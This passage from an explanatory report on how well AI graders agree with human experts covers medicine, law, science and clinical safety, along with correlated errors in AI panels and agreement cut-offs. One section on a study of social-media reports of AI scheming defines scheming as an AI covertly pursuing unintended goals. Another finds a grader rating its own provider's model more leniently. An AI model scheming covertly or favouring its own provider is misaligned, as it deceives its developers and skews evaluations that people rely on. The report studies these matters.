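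Higher agreement doesn't always mean better labels. A rule that labels a speech "emotive" only if it contains the word "heartbreaking" would produce near-perfect agreement but miss most emotive speeches. Nakamura and colleagues warn that forcing every unclear text into one category can raise agreement while making the labels less valid. They recommend revising the codebook until clearer instructions no longer settle disagreements, then treating the texts still in dispute as ambiguous.

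### Bounds for ambiguous texts

If some texts have no single correct label, the share of texts with a given property has no single correct value either. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range. The lower bound counts every ambiguous text as "no", and the upper bound counts them all as "yes".

Suppose a model labels 200 campaign messages and finds that 60 of them, or 30%, attack the opponent. Researchers judge 30 of the 200 messages to be ambiguous, including 12 that the model counted as attacks. That leaves 48 clear attacks:

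- Lower bound: 48 / 200 = 24%
- Upper bound: (48 + 30) / 200 = 39%

If the same calculation gave 41% to 50% for another party's messages, that party would have the higher share of attacks no matter how people read the ambiguous messages. If the ranges overlapped, which party had the higher share could depend on how people read those messages.

Researchers can estimate how many texts are ambiguous without checking every one, by starting with disagreement among models and correcting that estimate with a random sample that people review. Suppose the models' disagreement flags 30 of the 200 messages. In a random sample of 50 from all 200, reviewers find ten ambiguous messages, two more than the models flagged in that sample. Each reviewed message stands for four, so the estimate rises by 2 × 4 = 8, to 38. The range then widens from 15 to 19 percentage points.

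The simple version of this method assumes that the labels on unambiguous texts are correct, so it doesn't correct for a biased grader. Overlooking ambiguous texts makes the range too narrow. If a large share of the texts are ambiguous, the range may be too wide to be useful, and the researchers would do better to define the concept more clearly.

### Asking for every reasonable rating

Bounds show how much ambiguity affects an average, but they don't help a researcher choose between graders. Guerdan and colleagues address that problem by having raters mark every reasonable label, instead of the usual forced choice of one. A borderline reply can then get both "toxic" and "not toxic".

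Two raters can see the same ambiguity and resolve it differently. Suppose that of 100 chatbot replies, 60 are clearly harmless, 10 are clearly toxic, and 30 could reasonably get either label. Suppose also that experts, when they have to choose, give those 30 the benefit of the doubt and label them "not toxic".

Grader A recognises all three groups correctly but picks "toxic" for borderline replies when it has to choose. Grader B never notices that a reply is borderline and labels all 30 "not toxic". It also misses five clearly toxic replies and labels ten harmless ones "toxic". Now suppose a company wants to remove every reply that could reasonably count as toxic, and lets the experts and graders mark more than one label:

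| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts, forced choice | 70% | 85% |
| Agreement with experts on what to remove, all reasonable labels | 100% | 55% |

A forced-choice test would select grader B, even though grader A makes exactly the removal decisions that the experts' full ratings imply. Grader A loses 30 points on that test only because it breaks ties in the other direction.

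Guerdan and colleagues examined this effect on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models as graders. For each measure of agreement, they picked the best-scoring grader and checked how well it decided which outputs to filter and estimated how common a property is. Graders picked with standard forced-choice measures performed up to 31% worse than graders picked with their method, which compares how often people and the grader consider each label reasonable.

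That 31% is the largest loss they found, and it depends partly on a simulation. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers didn't know which other labels people would have accepted. They tried a range of assumptions about how often a person who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. Among the models themselves, this rate varied widely, from about 10% to 53% for the fluency of summaries.

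The best forced-choice measure compares the full distribution of the experts' labels with the grader's, instead of merging the experts' labels first. It did almost as well as the new method until the assumed rate for people reached about 20% to 30%. Researchers who have only forced choices can therefore avoid some of the loss by keeping every expert's vote.

Collecting new ratings for the whole dataset may not be necessary. In the simulations, a sample of 100 items with both kinds of ratings was enough to estimate how people resolve borderline items, and the graders selected this way were nearly as good. But marking every reasonable label takes more thought, so each rating may cost more.

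### When people need one label

Many uses still require one label per item. A moderator has to keep or remove a post, and an examiner has to award one mark. Nakamura and colleagues note that statistical methods for correcting a model's labels commonly assume one target label per text. If a grader has to make such decisions, the relevant test is how well it agrees with the experts' final decisions, including those on borderline items.

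Accepting more than one rating also risks excusing the grader's errors, because almost any error can look like a reasonable alternative to someone who wants the grader to pass. Experts should therefore decide which ratings are defensible without knowing which one the grader chose.

A rule for borderline items can often resolve the disagreement. For example, the instructions could define a reply as "unsafe" whenever a careful physician could reasonably consider it unsafe. The physicians may still differ on what is reasonable, but they no longer have to guess how to rate borderline replies, and the grader can follow the same rule. Guerdan and colleagues recommend such a rule wherever possible, or a clearly defined "maybe" option, before turning to multiple labels.

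Hate speech is a common test case because people's judgements depend on culture, context and what they think the writer meant. If groups consistently read posts differently, a majority label can leave out the smaller group's view, and a grader may need a separate test for each group. Still, annotators sometimes agree closely on subjective tasks. Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, studied three collections of social media posts with three annotators per post. Cohen's kappa between each annotator and the consensus of the other two averaged 0.84 for the Spanish collection and 0.47 and 0.48 for the two English ones.

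The three AI models in the study did much worse. The best, Mistral Nemo, had kappas of 0.30 to 0.34 with the human majority, and the other two had kappas close to zero. Piot and colleagues also used a measure designed for subjective tasks, which compares how well one group of raters reproduces another group's labels. The models still differed clearly from people on this measure, so legitimate disagreement among the annotators did not explain the gap.

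The study is weak evidence about current AI graders, because the models were small and the researchers gave them no definition of hate speech. In one of the English collections, the researchers counted posts labelled "offensive" as not hateful, but the prompt didn't mention this distinction. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore come from unclear instructions. Even so, when Piot and colleagues ranked hate speech classifiers using the models' labels, the order was similar to the one from human labels.

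## How closely do current AI graders agree with experts?

Grading with language models became popular after 2023, when Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between two chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, excluding ties. People agreed with one another about as often.

A year later, Bavaresco and colleagues tested whether the result held more widely. For JUDGE-BENCH, they gathered 20 datasets with human annotations and measured how well 11 models reproduced the annotations. Agreement varied widely between models, datasets and the properties being rated, so they advised researchers to validate a grader on each new task. The models they tested are now outdated, but results from 2025 and 2026 vary just as much.

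### Medicine

The broadest survey is the healthcare review by Li and colleagues. Only a small share of its 134 studies reported each of the common measures of agreement with experts:

| Measure | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 13 | 66% | 83% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Correlation with expert scores | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

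(The review's discussion section gives 0.93 as the top of the range for kappa, but its results contain nothing above 0.88.)

These medians probably overstate how well the typical grader agrees with experts. Researchers usually check a grader because they want to use it, so if it agrees poorly with the experts, they are likely to rewrite the prompt or switch models before they publish. The medians also exclude studies in which nobody checked the grader.

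The reference also differs from study to study. The lowest agreement in the pool is 66%, so the pool can't include the 51% agreement with the majority from the study of medical summaries discussed earlier. If the pool includes that study, it must use the more lenient figure of 83%.

The median agreement of 83% and the median kappa of 0.78 don't describe the same typical grader. With two equally common labels, 83% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.66, and a kappa of 0.78 requires 89% agreement. The studies that reported kappa therefore probably had better graders, easier items or more labels. The review also gives no pooled figure for agreement between experts, so we can't tell whether a second physician would do better or worse than 0.78. Many of the graders are also old by now. The most common was GPT-4o, a 2024 model used in 34 of the studies.

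*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Japan, is more informative because it measured physicians and recent graders on the same material. It adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese medicine, for example by replacing foreign emergency numbers with Japan's 119. For each conversation, two physicians independently judged whether a chatbot's reply met each criterion. They agreed on 75.6% of the 911 criteria that both judged in the same wording (kappa 0.51). A group of authors that included physicians then settled the disagreements, producing 997 adjudicated labels.

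The researchers tested five models as graders, some of them at several reasoning settings, which made nine graders in all. Their kappas with the adjudicated labels ranged from 0.59 to 0.70. All nine were above the physicians' 0.51, but as Hisada and colleagues point out, adjudication removes some of the noise in individual judgements. The physicians themselves also matched the adjudicated labels better than they matched each other:

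| Compared with the adjudicated labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| One physician | 0.898 |
| The other physician | 0.858 |
| Best grader (Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning) | 0.851 |
| Weakest grader (GPT-6.1-Sol) | 0.795 |

This second comparison favours the physicians, because their own judgements helped determine the labels. Hisada and colleagues don't report how often the grader agreed with a single physician, but their figures allow a rough estimate. "Met" and "not met" were about equally common, so macro-F1 is close to percent agreement. The figures also imply that the adjudicators almost never overruled the two physicians when the physicians agreed. When the physicians disagreed, each grader's label matched exactly one of theirs.

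To average below 75.6% agreement with a single physician, the best grader would therefore have to match the adjudicated label on at least 89% of the disputed items and at most 84% of the undisputed ones. A grader is unlikely to match the label more often on disputed items, so the best grader probably agreed with individual physicians more often than the physicians agreed with each other. The same calculation is inconclusive for the weakest grader.

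A smaller check in English gave the opposite result. It used the 52 conversations for which the original HealthBench data include physicians' judgements of English replies. The graders' macro-F1 with those physicians was 0.667 to 0.674, compared with 0.728 among the physicians themselves. Together, the two results suggest that current graders are close to an ordinary physician on this kind of task, but they don't settle which is better.

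### Skills and creativity

A physician checking one criterion can look for one thing in the reply. It is harder to rate how well someone handled a conflict during a half-hour conversation, and trained raters agree only moderately.

In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (Globerson, Keeling and colleagues, 2026), 188 young adults worked on group tasks with AI teammates, producing 373 conversations. Two education specialists rated conflict resolution and project management from 1 to 4, or marked that a conversation contained too little evidence. Both specialists rated about a quarter of the conversations. Even after several rounds of calibration, their kappas with each other were only 0.45 to 0.64, depending on the skill and on whether they were scoring it or deciding if there was enough evidence to score.

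The AI grader's agreement with the specialists was in a similar range, although the researchers show it only in a chart. This is a fairer comparison than one with a consensus label. Gemini 3.0 rated each of the participant's turns 20 times, and a regression model trained on the human ratings then converted its ratings into a score for the conversation. Although the researchers tested the grader on conversations they had left out of the training, the regression could still learn how strict these particular raters were, an advantage that a grader working only from written instructions lacks.

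The same researchers also graded creative work by school students, who designed a news segment based on a short story. They used 100 submissions to improve the prompt and the rubric, and another 180 to test the grader. On individual items, scored from 0 to 2, the grader's kappa with the experts was 0.66. The correlation between their total scores was higher, at 0.88, partly because errors on single items can cancel in a total. The researchers don't report how well the experts agreed with one another on these submissions, so it's hard to say whether 0.66 is good.

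### Legal search

The graders fell clearly short of the experts in the legal study. In *NORMASTCU*, Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026) built a test collection for searching the regulations of Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts. For 812 pairs of a query and a document, four of the court's auditors judged whether the document was irrelevant, partly relevant or relevant, though no auditor judged every pair. DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Sabiazinho-4, a Brazilian model, then judged the same pairs, each with two prompts.

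| Raters | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Auditors with one another | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Graders with auditors | 0.32 to 0.53 |
| Graders with one another | 0.63 to 0.91 |

The 0.91 is the agreement between GPT-5 mini's grades under its two prompts, so it mostly measures the model's consistency with itself. But every pair of graders agreed more closely with each other than any grader did with an auditor. The human-rights study described earlier found the same pattern.

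The graders' main shared error was scoring too high, by between 0.08 and 0.52 points on a scale from 0 to 2 when averaged over all pairs. The auditors marked between 57% and 67% of their pairs as irrelevant, while the graders did so for only 26% to 52%. The graders agreed with the auditors 48% to 77% of the time on the 360 pairs that every auditor called irrelevant, compared with 71% to 86% on the 66 pairs that every auditor called relevant. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the smallest bias and the highest agreement with the auditors. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before scoring barely changed the size of their errors.

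The auditors had helped to curate the collection, so they also knew things that the graders didn't. The queries they judged were short and came without any statement of what the user wanted. "Rules of procedure", for example, could refer to the court's own rules or to those of its training institute. On 18% of the pairs, one auditor chose "relevant" and another "irrelevant". Some of the gap between graders and auditors may reflect local knowledge that a better prompt could supply.

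Fernandes and colleagues wanted the labels mainly to compare search systems, and for that purpose the graders did better than their kappas suggest. The researchers ranked 15 systems with each grader's labels and compared the order with the one from the auditors' averaged labels. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, and treated 0.9 as practically equivalent:

| Measure of search quality | Graders' tau |
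|---|---|
| How high the first relevant document appears | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| Quality of the top ten, with more weight on higher places | 0.81 to 0.92 |
| Share of the top ten that is relevant | 0.79 to 0.87 |
| Share of all relevant documents found in the top ten | 0.77 to 0.85 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed best with the auditors on single documents but scored lowest on the first measure, at 0.83 and 0.85, while the other two models reached 0.94. So the grader with the highest kappa isn't necessarily the best for ranking systems. The correlations are somewhat uncertain because the test used only 46 queries and eight of the 15 systems were versions of the same keyword search.

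### Scientific formulas

Graders came much closer to the experts in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, where they judged formulas that AI models had proposed. GPT-4.1 decided whether a formula written from memory had the same form as the published one. GPT-5.4 mini checked whether proposed laws met a list of scientific requirements, and used a five-level scale to rate how much of a hidden formula a model had recovered. For each of these three scores, five researchers with scientific training labelled 135 sampled items without seeing the grader's label.

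| Score | Exact agreement with the experts' merged label | Grader's kappa with the merged label | Average kappa between two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same form as the published formula | 89% | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Scientific requirements met | 92% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Hidden formula recovered (quadratic weights) | 67% | 0.84 | 0.84 |

For scientific requirements, the grader's kappa with the merged labels was below the average between two experts and level with the lowest pair. This result is weaker than it looks, because merged labels are easier to match than a single expert's labels. The study also reports kappas of 0.66 to 0.88 between individual experts and the graders across the three scores, compared with 0.62 to 0.91 between pairs of experts. The graders' agreement with individual experts was therefore roughly similar to the experts' agreement with each other.

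The low exact agreement on recovered formulas matters less, because 98.5% of the grader's ratings were within one level of the experts' label. The kappas are high partly because the researchers drew items evenly across the grader's score levels, which gives a wider spread than most real collections have. They also asked for judgements with a fairly definite answer, and GPT-5.4 mini could run code to test how a formula behaved.

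### Reports of AI scheming

In *Scheming in the wild*, a study of AI incidents, a grader seems to beat the experts. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for reports of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its users or developers did not intend. To choose a grader, they had two expert reviewers score 52 posts on a scale that goes up to 9. The reviewers' quadratic weighted kappa with each other was 0.70. The researchers then averaged the two scores, or had the reviewers discuss a post if their scores differed by more than two points, and compared nine models with the result. The study reports that the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, exceeded the agreement between the humans, with a kappa of 0.77.

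The 0.70 is the kappa between the two reviewers, while the 0.77 is the model's agreement with their consensus. To make them comparable, we can divide the 0.77 by the correction factor used earlier for the emotional-support study. Here the factor is 4 / (3 + 0.70) = 1.08, so 0.77 with the consensus corresponds to about 0.71 with a single reviewer. This estimate is rough, partly because it ignores the scores that the reviewers changed after discussion.

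On this estimate, the model was about as good as one reviewer. That may slightly overstate its performance, because the researchers picked it as the best of nine models using the same 52 posts on which they reported its kappa, so some of its lead could be luck.

The 52 posts were also very different from the posts the model went on to grade, because the researchers had chosen them to include examples of each kind of scheming-related behaviour as well as posts without any. In the main study, the model scored 183,420 posts and gave 895 of them (about 0.5%) a score of 5 or more, which counted as credible evidence. If it wrongly gave such a score to one harmless post in 200, it would produce about 900 false reports. A test on 52 posts is too small to rule out that error rate, even if the kappa is high.

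### Where agreement is high, and which way graders err

Whether a grader appears to match the experts depends partly on the reference. The table leaves out the first scientific score, where the two kappas were almost equal.

| Study | Experts with one another | Grader with experts | Reference for the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hisada and colleagues, medical criteria in Japanese | 0.51 | 0.59 to 0.70 | Adjudicated label |
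| Shaffer Shane and colleagues, scheming reports | 0.70 | 0.77 (best of nine) | Consensus of two |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, requirements met | 0.87 | 0.82 | Merged label of five |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, formula recovered | 0.84 | 0.84 | Merged label of five |
| Globerson and colleagues, collaboration | 0.45 to 0.64 | Similar range | Individual experts |
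| Fernandes and colleagues, legal relevance | 0.55 to 0.73 | 0.32 to 0.53 | Individual experts |

All the graders that clearly outperformed the experts were compared with a consensus or adjudicated label, while those compared with individual experts only matched the experts or did worse. The Japanese study is the best evidence that a grader can outperform experts, since its best grader probably stays ahead after a correction.

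Agreement also depends on the kind of judgement, and tends to be high when a grader checks a specific, well-defined claim. In one of the studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, a grader checked 13,290 statements from accounts of hospital stays and agreed with experts on 89% of them. Agreement was lower for counselling replies. It was 73% in one study, and in another GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with those of experts.

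But agreement isn't always high on factual tasks. The lowest percentage agreement in the review, 66%, comes from a technical task in which GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a biomedical term matched a database entry exactly, was broader or narrower, or was unrelated. Small changes to the items can also greatly reduce agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it validated medical concepts, but 0.24 after researchers altered the concepts.

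Graders often agree less with people on tasks where people agree less with one another, as in the political-science coding described earlier. The legal study is an exception. Its auditors agreed with one another more than the Japanese physicians did (though the two kappas aren't strictly comparable), yet its graders did much worse than those in the physician study.

The choice of model can matter as much as the task. On the same 52 posts about scheming, the best model's kappa was 0.77 and the weakest model's was no higher than 0.40. Larger or more expensive models aren't always better graders. In the Japanese study, Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card, did as well as Claude Opus 5.5 and better than GPT-6.1-Sol. Letting Qwen reason before it answered lowered its macro-F1 from 0.851 to between 0.820 and 0.825.

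Some AI graders are too generous and others too strict. Those in the legal study were too generous, and Li and colleagues describe an AI examiner in medical education that marked leniently until it was instructed to be stricter. In the Japanese study, all nine graders were too strict, scoring conversations between 0.05 and 0.22 points below the physicians' adjudicated labels on a scale with a maximum of 1.

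The instructions may explain part of this difference. HealthBench's grading prompt, which the Japanese study translated, requires the grader to mark a criterion "not met" if any part of it is missing. The Brazilian auditors' definition of "partly relevant" included any document that mentions the topic of the query, and a model that applies such a definition literally will label many documents partly relevant. A researcher therefore can't reuse another study's correction for leniency.

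## Does a majority vote of several AI graders come closer to the experts?

An AI panel combines the labels of several AI graders, usually by majority vote, in the hope of improving on a single grader as a panel of experts improves on a single expert. In most studies, the panel matches the experts better than its average member does, but often no better than its best member, because language models tend to make mistakes on the same items.

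### How shared errors weaken a vote

If three graders are each right on 80% of items and make independent errors, their majority label is right 89.6% of the time, as with the three experts in the earlier example. Suppose instead that all three always give the same answer on half of the items and make independent errors on the other half. The vote is then only as accurate as one grader on the first half, so its overall accuracy is 0.5 × 89.6% + 0.5 × 80% = 84.8%. If the three give the same answer on every item, the vote is right 80% of the time, the same as one grader alone.

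Researchers often express this loss as a number of effective votes. For n graders whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

When three graders share their answers on half of the items, their correlation ρ is 0.5 and they are equivalent to 1.5 independent votes. Adding more graders with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/ρ, or two votes.

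In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority label of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

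Some of these errors may be reasonable interpretations, because people also disagreed on many of the items. But ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 independent votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Models from different developers still share errors, and better models may share more of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. The three models were right 92% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes their three votes worth 1.4 independent ones. On 300 pairs about safety,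 the majority vote was less accurate (68%) than the average model (71%).

Asking one model repeatedly has the same drawback. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) used AI graders to predict the results of A/B tests (experiments that compare two versions of a product). Sixteen votes from one model were equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.6 independent votes.

Shared errors also affect significance tests. If ten graders compare two systems on 100 items, the researcher has 1,000 votes but only 100 independent items. Hossain and colleagues found that up to 28% of their comparisons showed a significant difference when they treated every vote as a separate observation, but not when they treated each item as one observation.

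### The panel and its best member

Kohli also compared the vote of all nine models with the best single model on each task:

| Task | Vote of nine | Best single grader |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences, first collection | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Relation between two sentences, second collection | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Likelier of two explanations | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Better of two answers | 92.7% | 95.5% |

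This comparison favours the single grader, because Kohli needed the correct labels to identify it. The best model was Qwen3-32B on the first collection and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second, so a researcher without human labels would not have known which to use. On the first collection, the nine models averaged 67.5% accuracy. The vote was 4.5 points better than a model picked at random would be on average, so a panel is a reasonable choice for someone who can't test the graders first.

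Some panels do beat all their members. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth only 2.6 votes, yet the panel outperformed every one of them. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a model from a new family added more than a new prompt did. The ten-model panel of Grolleau and colleagues also agreed with the physicians' majority better than single graders did. (The paper's text says it beat all of them, but a figure caption says "most".)

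### Replies to people with psychosis

A panel of AI graders did not help in a study of how chatbots respond to users with delusions or hallucinations. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) turned published case descriptions into 16 first-person messages and collected replies from four chatbots. With three clinical psychologists and two psychiatrists, they wrote seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a reply validates the delusion or fails to suggest professional help.

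Two human raters independently applied the criteria to all 64 replies, making 448 judgements each. Their kappa was 0.80. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a consensus label for each. The raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, so the labels are not expert ratings in the usual sense.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.75 with the human consensus, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi K2 0.56. The majority vote of the three reached 0.74. That is too close to Gemini's score to say which is better, but adding the two weaker graders helped little.

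Shared errors explain much of this. If graders make independent errors, the kappa between any two of them should be close to the product of their kappas with the correct labels. Taking the human consensus as correct gives these figures:

| Pair of graders | Kappa expected with independent errors | Actual kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Qwen | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Gemini and Kimi | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Qwen and Kimi | 0.38 | 0.58 |

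All three pairs of graders agreed more often than they would have if their errors were independent. With independent errors and equally common labels, the vote's kappa would have been about 0.85. Mistakes in the human consensus may explain part of the gap, because graders that correctly reject a wrong label all appear to make the same error.

The vote's agreement also varied greatly by criterion. Its kappa was 0.97 for whether the reply fails to suggest professional help, but only 0.34 for whether it encourages or embellishes the delusion. Reese and colleagues suggest that embellishment is harder to define. With 64 replies per criterion, these values are imprecise, but the overall 0.74 is a poor guide for a researcher who mainly wants to detect replies that embellish delusions.

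### A panel that agrees with clinicians more than they agree with each other

The best result for a panel comes from *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), which tests how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide or self-harm. Three clinicians labelled whether replies in 75 conversations met particular criteria. The researchers then tried all 455 possible panels of three from 15 candidate graders, and the best was Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick.

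| Comparison | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| One clinician with another | 0.640 |
| AI panel with one clinician, average of three | 0.732 |
| AI panel with the clinicians' majority | 0.821 |

Choosing the best of 455 panels could have inflated the chosen panel's score, but cross-validation, which tests each chosen panel on conversations that weren't used to choose it, still gave 0.726. The panel therefore predicts a clinician's labels better than another clinician does, which supports using it in place of one annotator.

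Rein and colleagues note that this result doesn't show that the panel is more expert than the clinicians. The panel's three votes average out some noise, while each clinician has only one vote. If clinicians made independent errors and the labels were balanced, a majority of three clinicians would have a kappa of about 0.76 with a fourth. By that estimate, the AI panel is better than one clinician and perhaps slightly worse than a majority of three.

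### Graders from the same provider, and stricter voting rules

A panel can also limit the influence of a grader that favours its own provider's model. For *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, the researcher deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations. A good reply would point out that information is missing, express uncertainty or ask a question. Four models replied, and the same four then graded all the replies. The table shows how often each model gave a confident answer anyway:

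| Model that replied | Graded by GPT-5.5 | Graded by the three models from other providers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

GPT-5.5 ranked second safest when it graded itself and nearly the worst when the others graded it. Part of the 16-point gap is because GPT-5.5 was lenient towards every model. About 10 points remain after adjusting for that, although 50 replies are too few to be sure of this for GPT-5.5 alone. Across all four models, a same-provider effect this strong would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The cause may be familiarity with a writing style rather than the provider itself. When all four graders voted, removing any one of them did not change the ranking of the models.

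A stable ranking doesn't mean that the panel applies the clinicians' standard. Two independent clinicians judged 50 of the replies and agreed on 74% of them, with a kappa of 0.47. One accepted 52% of the replies and the other 70%. How well the panel matched them depended on the voting rule:

| Rule for accepting a reply | Replies accepted | Kappa with the stricter clinician | Kappa with the more lenient clinician |
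|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of four graders accept it | 82% | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| At least three accept it | 70% | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| All four accept it | 62% | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Grok 4.3 alone accepts it | 66% | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Requiring a unanimous vote to accept a reply agreed best with the stricter clinician's judgments, because the graders mostly erred by being too lenient. Compared with the two-vote rule, it cut wrongly accepted replies from 16 to 8 and raised wrongly rejected ones only from 1 to 3. When judged against the more lenient clinician, it wrongly rejected 9 replies and had little advantage.

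The evidence for unanimity is weak because the study compared eight rules on the same 50 replies, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.56 runs from 0.27 to 0.79. Even when all four graders accepted a reply, the stricter clinician rejected it about a quarter of the time.

If the AI graders share a bias, correcting it requires some expert ratings, whatever the voting rule. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) had models from three providers score diagnoses, then used scores from panels of specialists to adjust the AI panel's scale. Researchers can also use expert ratings to choose a voting rule, provided they test that rule on other items. Hossain and colleagues built a program that uses 100 human-labelled examples to choose a rule. It chose a plain majority vote for each of eight collections of factual claims.

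### Modelling the errors that graders share

Another approach is to estimate which graders make the same mistakes and discount their agreement. Dawid and Skene's model can't do this because it assumes that graders' errors are independent. Suppose four graders are each right 80% of the time, but three are copies of one model. The copies say "yes" and the fourth grader says "no". If both labels are equally common, a method that assumes independence gives a 94% probability of "yes". The correct probability is 50%, because the three copies count as one vote.

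Balasubramanian and colleagues use an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets whose neighbouring parts tend to align. For each possible true label, the model gives a pattern of votes this probability:

log P(votes | label) = constant + Σ hⱼvⱼ + Σ Wⱼₖvⱼvₖ

Here vⱼ is 1 if grader j answers "yes" and 0 if it answers "no". The number hⱼ describes the grader's own tendency to answer "yes". For each pair of graders, the model adds a coupling Wⱼₖ, which is positive if they answer "yes" together more often than their separate tendencies would produce. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each label. Like Dawid and Skene's method, the procedure estimates all these numbers without an answer key.

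If the couplings are the same for both true labels, the result is still a weighted vote, but with weights corrected for shared errors. If the couplings differ, how much the graders agree is also evidence about the true label. In an extreme case from the paper, every grader votes "yes" half the time whatever the true label. When the true label is "yes", most graders give the same answer, which may be "yes" or "no". When it is "no", their votes split about evenly. A method that assumes independence can't infer the label from these votes, but with enough graders the Ising model is almost always right.

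The researchers tested the method with ten graders on three tasks, judging whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic and whether a summary is correct:

| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority vote | 80.4% | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Weighted vote, independent errors | 82.0% | 69.4% | 73.7% |
| Ising model, same couplings for both labels | 89.9% | 78.0% | 80.6% |
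| Ising model, separate couplings | 91.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% |

The Ising models beat the independent weighted vote by 6 to 10 points. The strongest coupling on every task was between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But this table doesn't include the best single grader, so it doesn't show whether the method would beat using that grader alone. The labels are also a limited test of agreement with experts, since the toxicity labels came from a vote of annotators and the incorrect summaries were generated deliberately. The method also needs a lot of data, since ten graders form 45 pairs, and the researchers used 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items per task to estimate the couplings.

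Kohli is more pessimistic and argues that no weighting scheme can recover information that the graders don't have. In Kohli's tests, Dawid and Skene's model and weights based on accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual vote and a vote with independent errors. But neither method accounts for shared errors, so these results don't count against the Ising model. Kohli also tried weights based on error correlations, which closed 21% of the gap on one task but did worse than a plain majority on another.

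## How high must agreement be, and how many items does it take to show it?

A trial of an AI grader or a panel produces an agreement score, such as a kappa of 0.74, and someone must decide whether it is high enough. Most papers cite a fixed cut-off, usually one from medical statistics, the analysis of news texts or essay scoring.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, gave verbal labels to ranges of kappa:

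| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients into four classes, from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. The published tables give a kappa of 0.21 for the Winnipeg patients and 0.30 for the New Orleans patients.

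Later writers changed the labels. Kowalska and colleagues note that the kappa of 0.18 for the dogs' left eyes is "slight" on Landis and Koch's scale but "poor" on two others. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites 0.60 as an industry standard for strong agreement, which Landis and Koch would call moderate, and adds that the threshold in many texts is 0.80.

The labels also do little to make researchers' conclusions consistent. *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging* (Quinn, Tryposkiadis and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 79 studies of how consistently observers interpret medical images. Most of those that reported a kappa used Landis and Koch's labels, which have no connection to clinical importance. Among the studies that reached a favourable conclusion, kappas ranged from −0.05 to 1.00.

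Researchers who code newspaper articles and similar texts usually follow Klaus Krippendorff's cut-offs for alpha. They rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.800, and discard anything lower. These cut-offs are conventions, and the minimum should be higher when a wrong conclusion would have serious consequences.

The rule closest to AI grading comes from automated essay scoring, where Williamson, Xi and Breyer proposed it in 2012. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, a memorandum from the testing organisation ETS, describe its three conditions:

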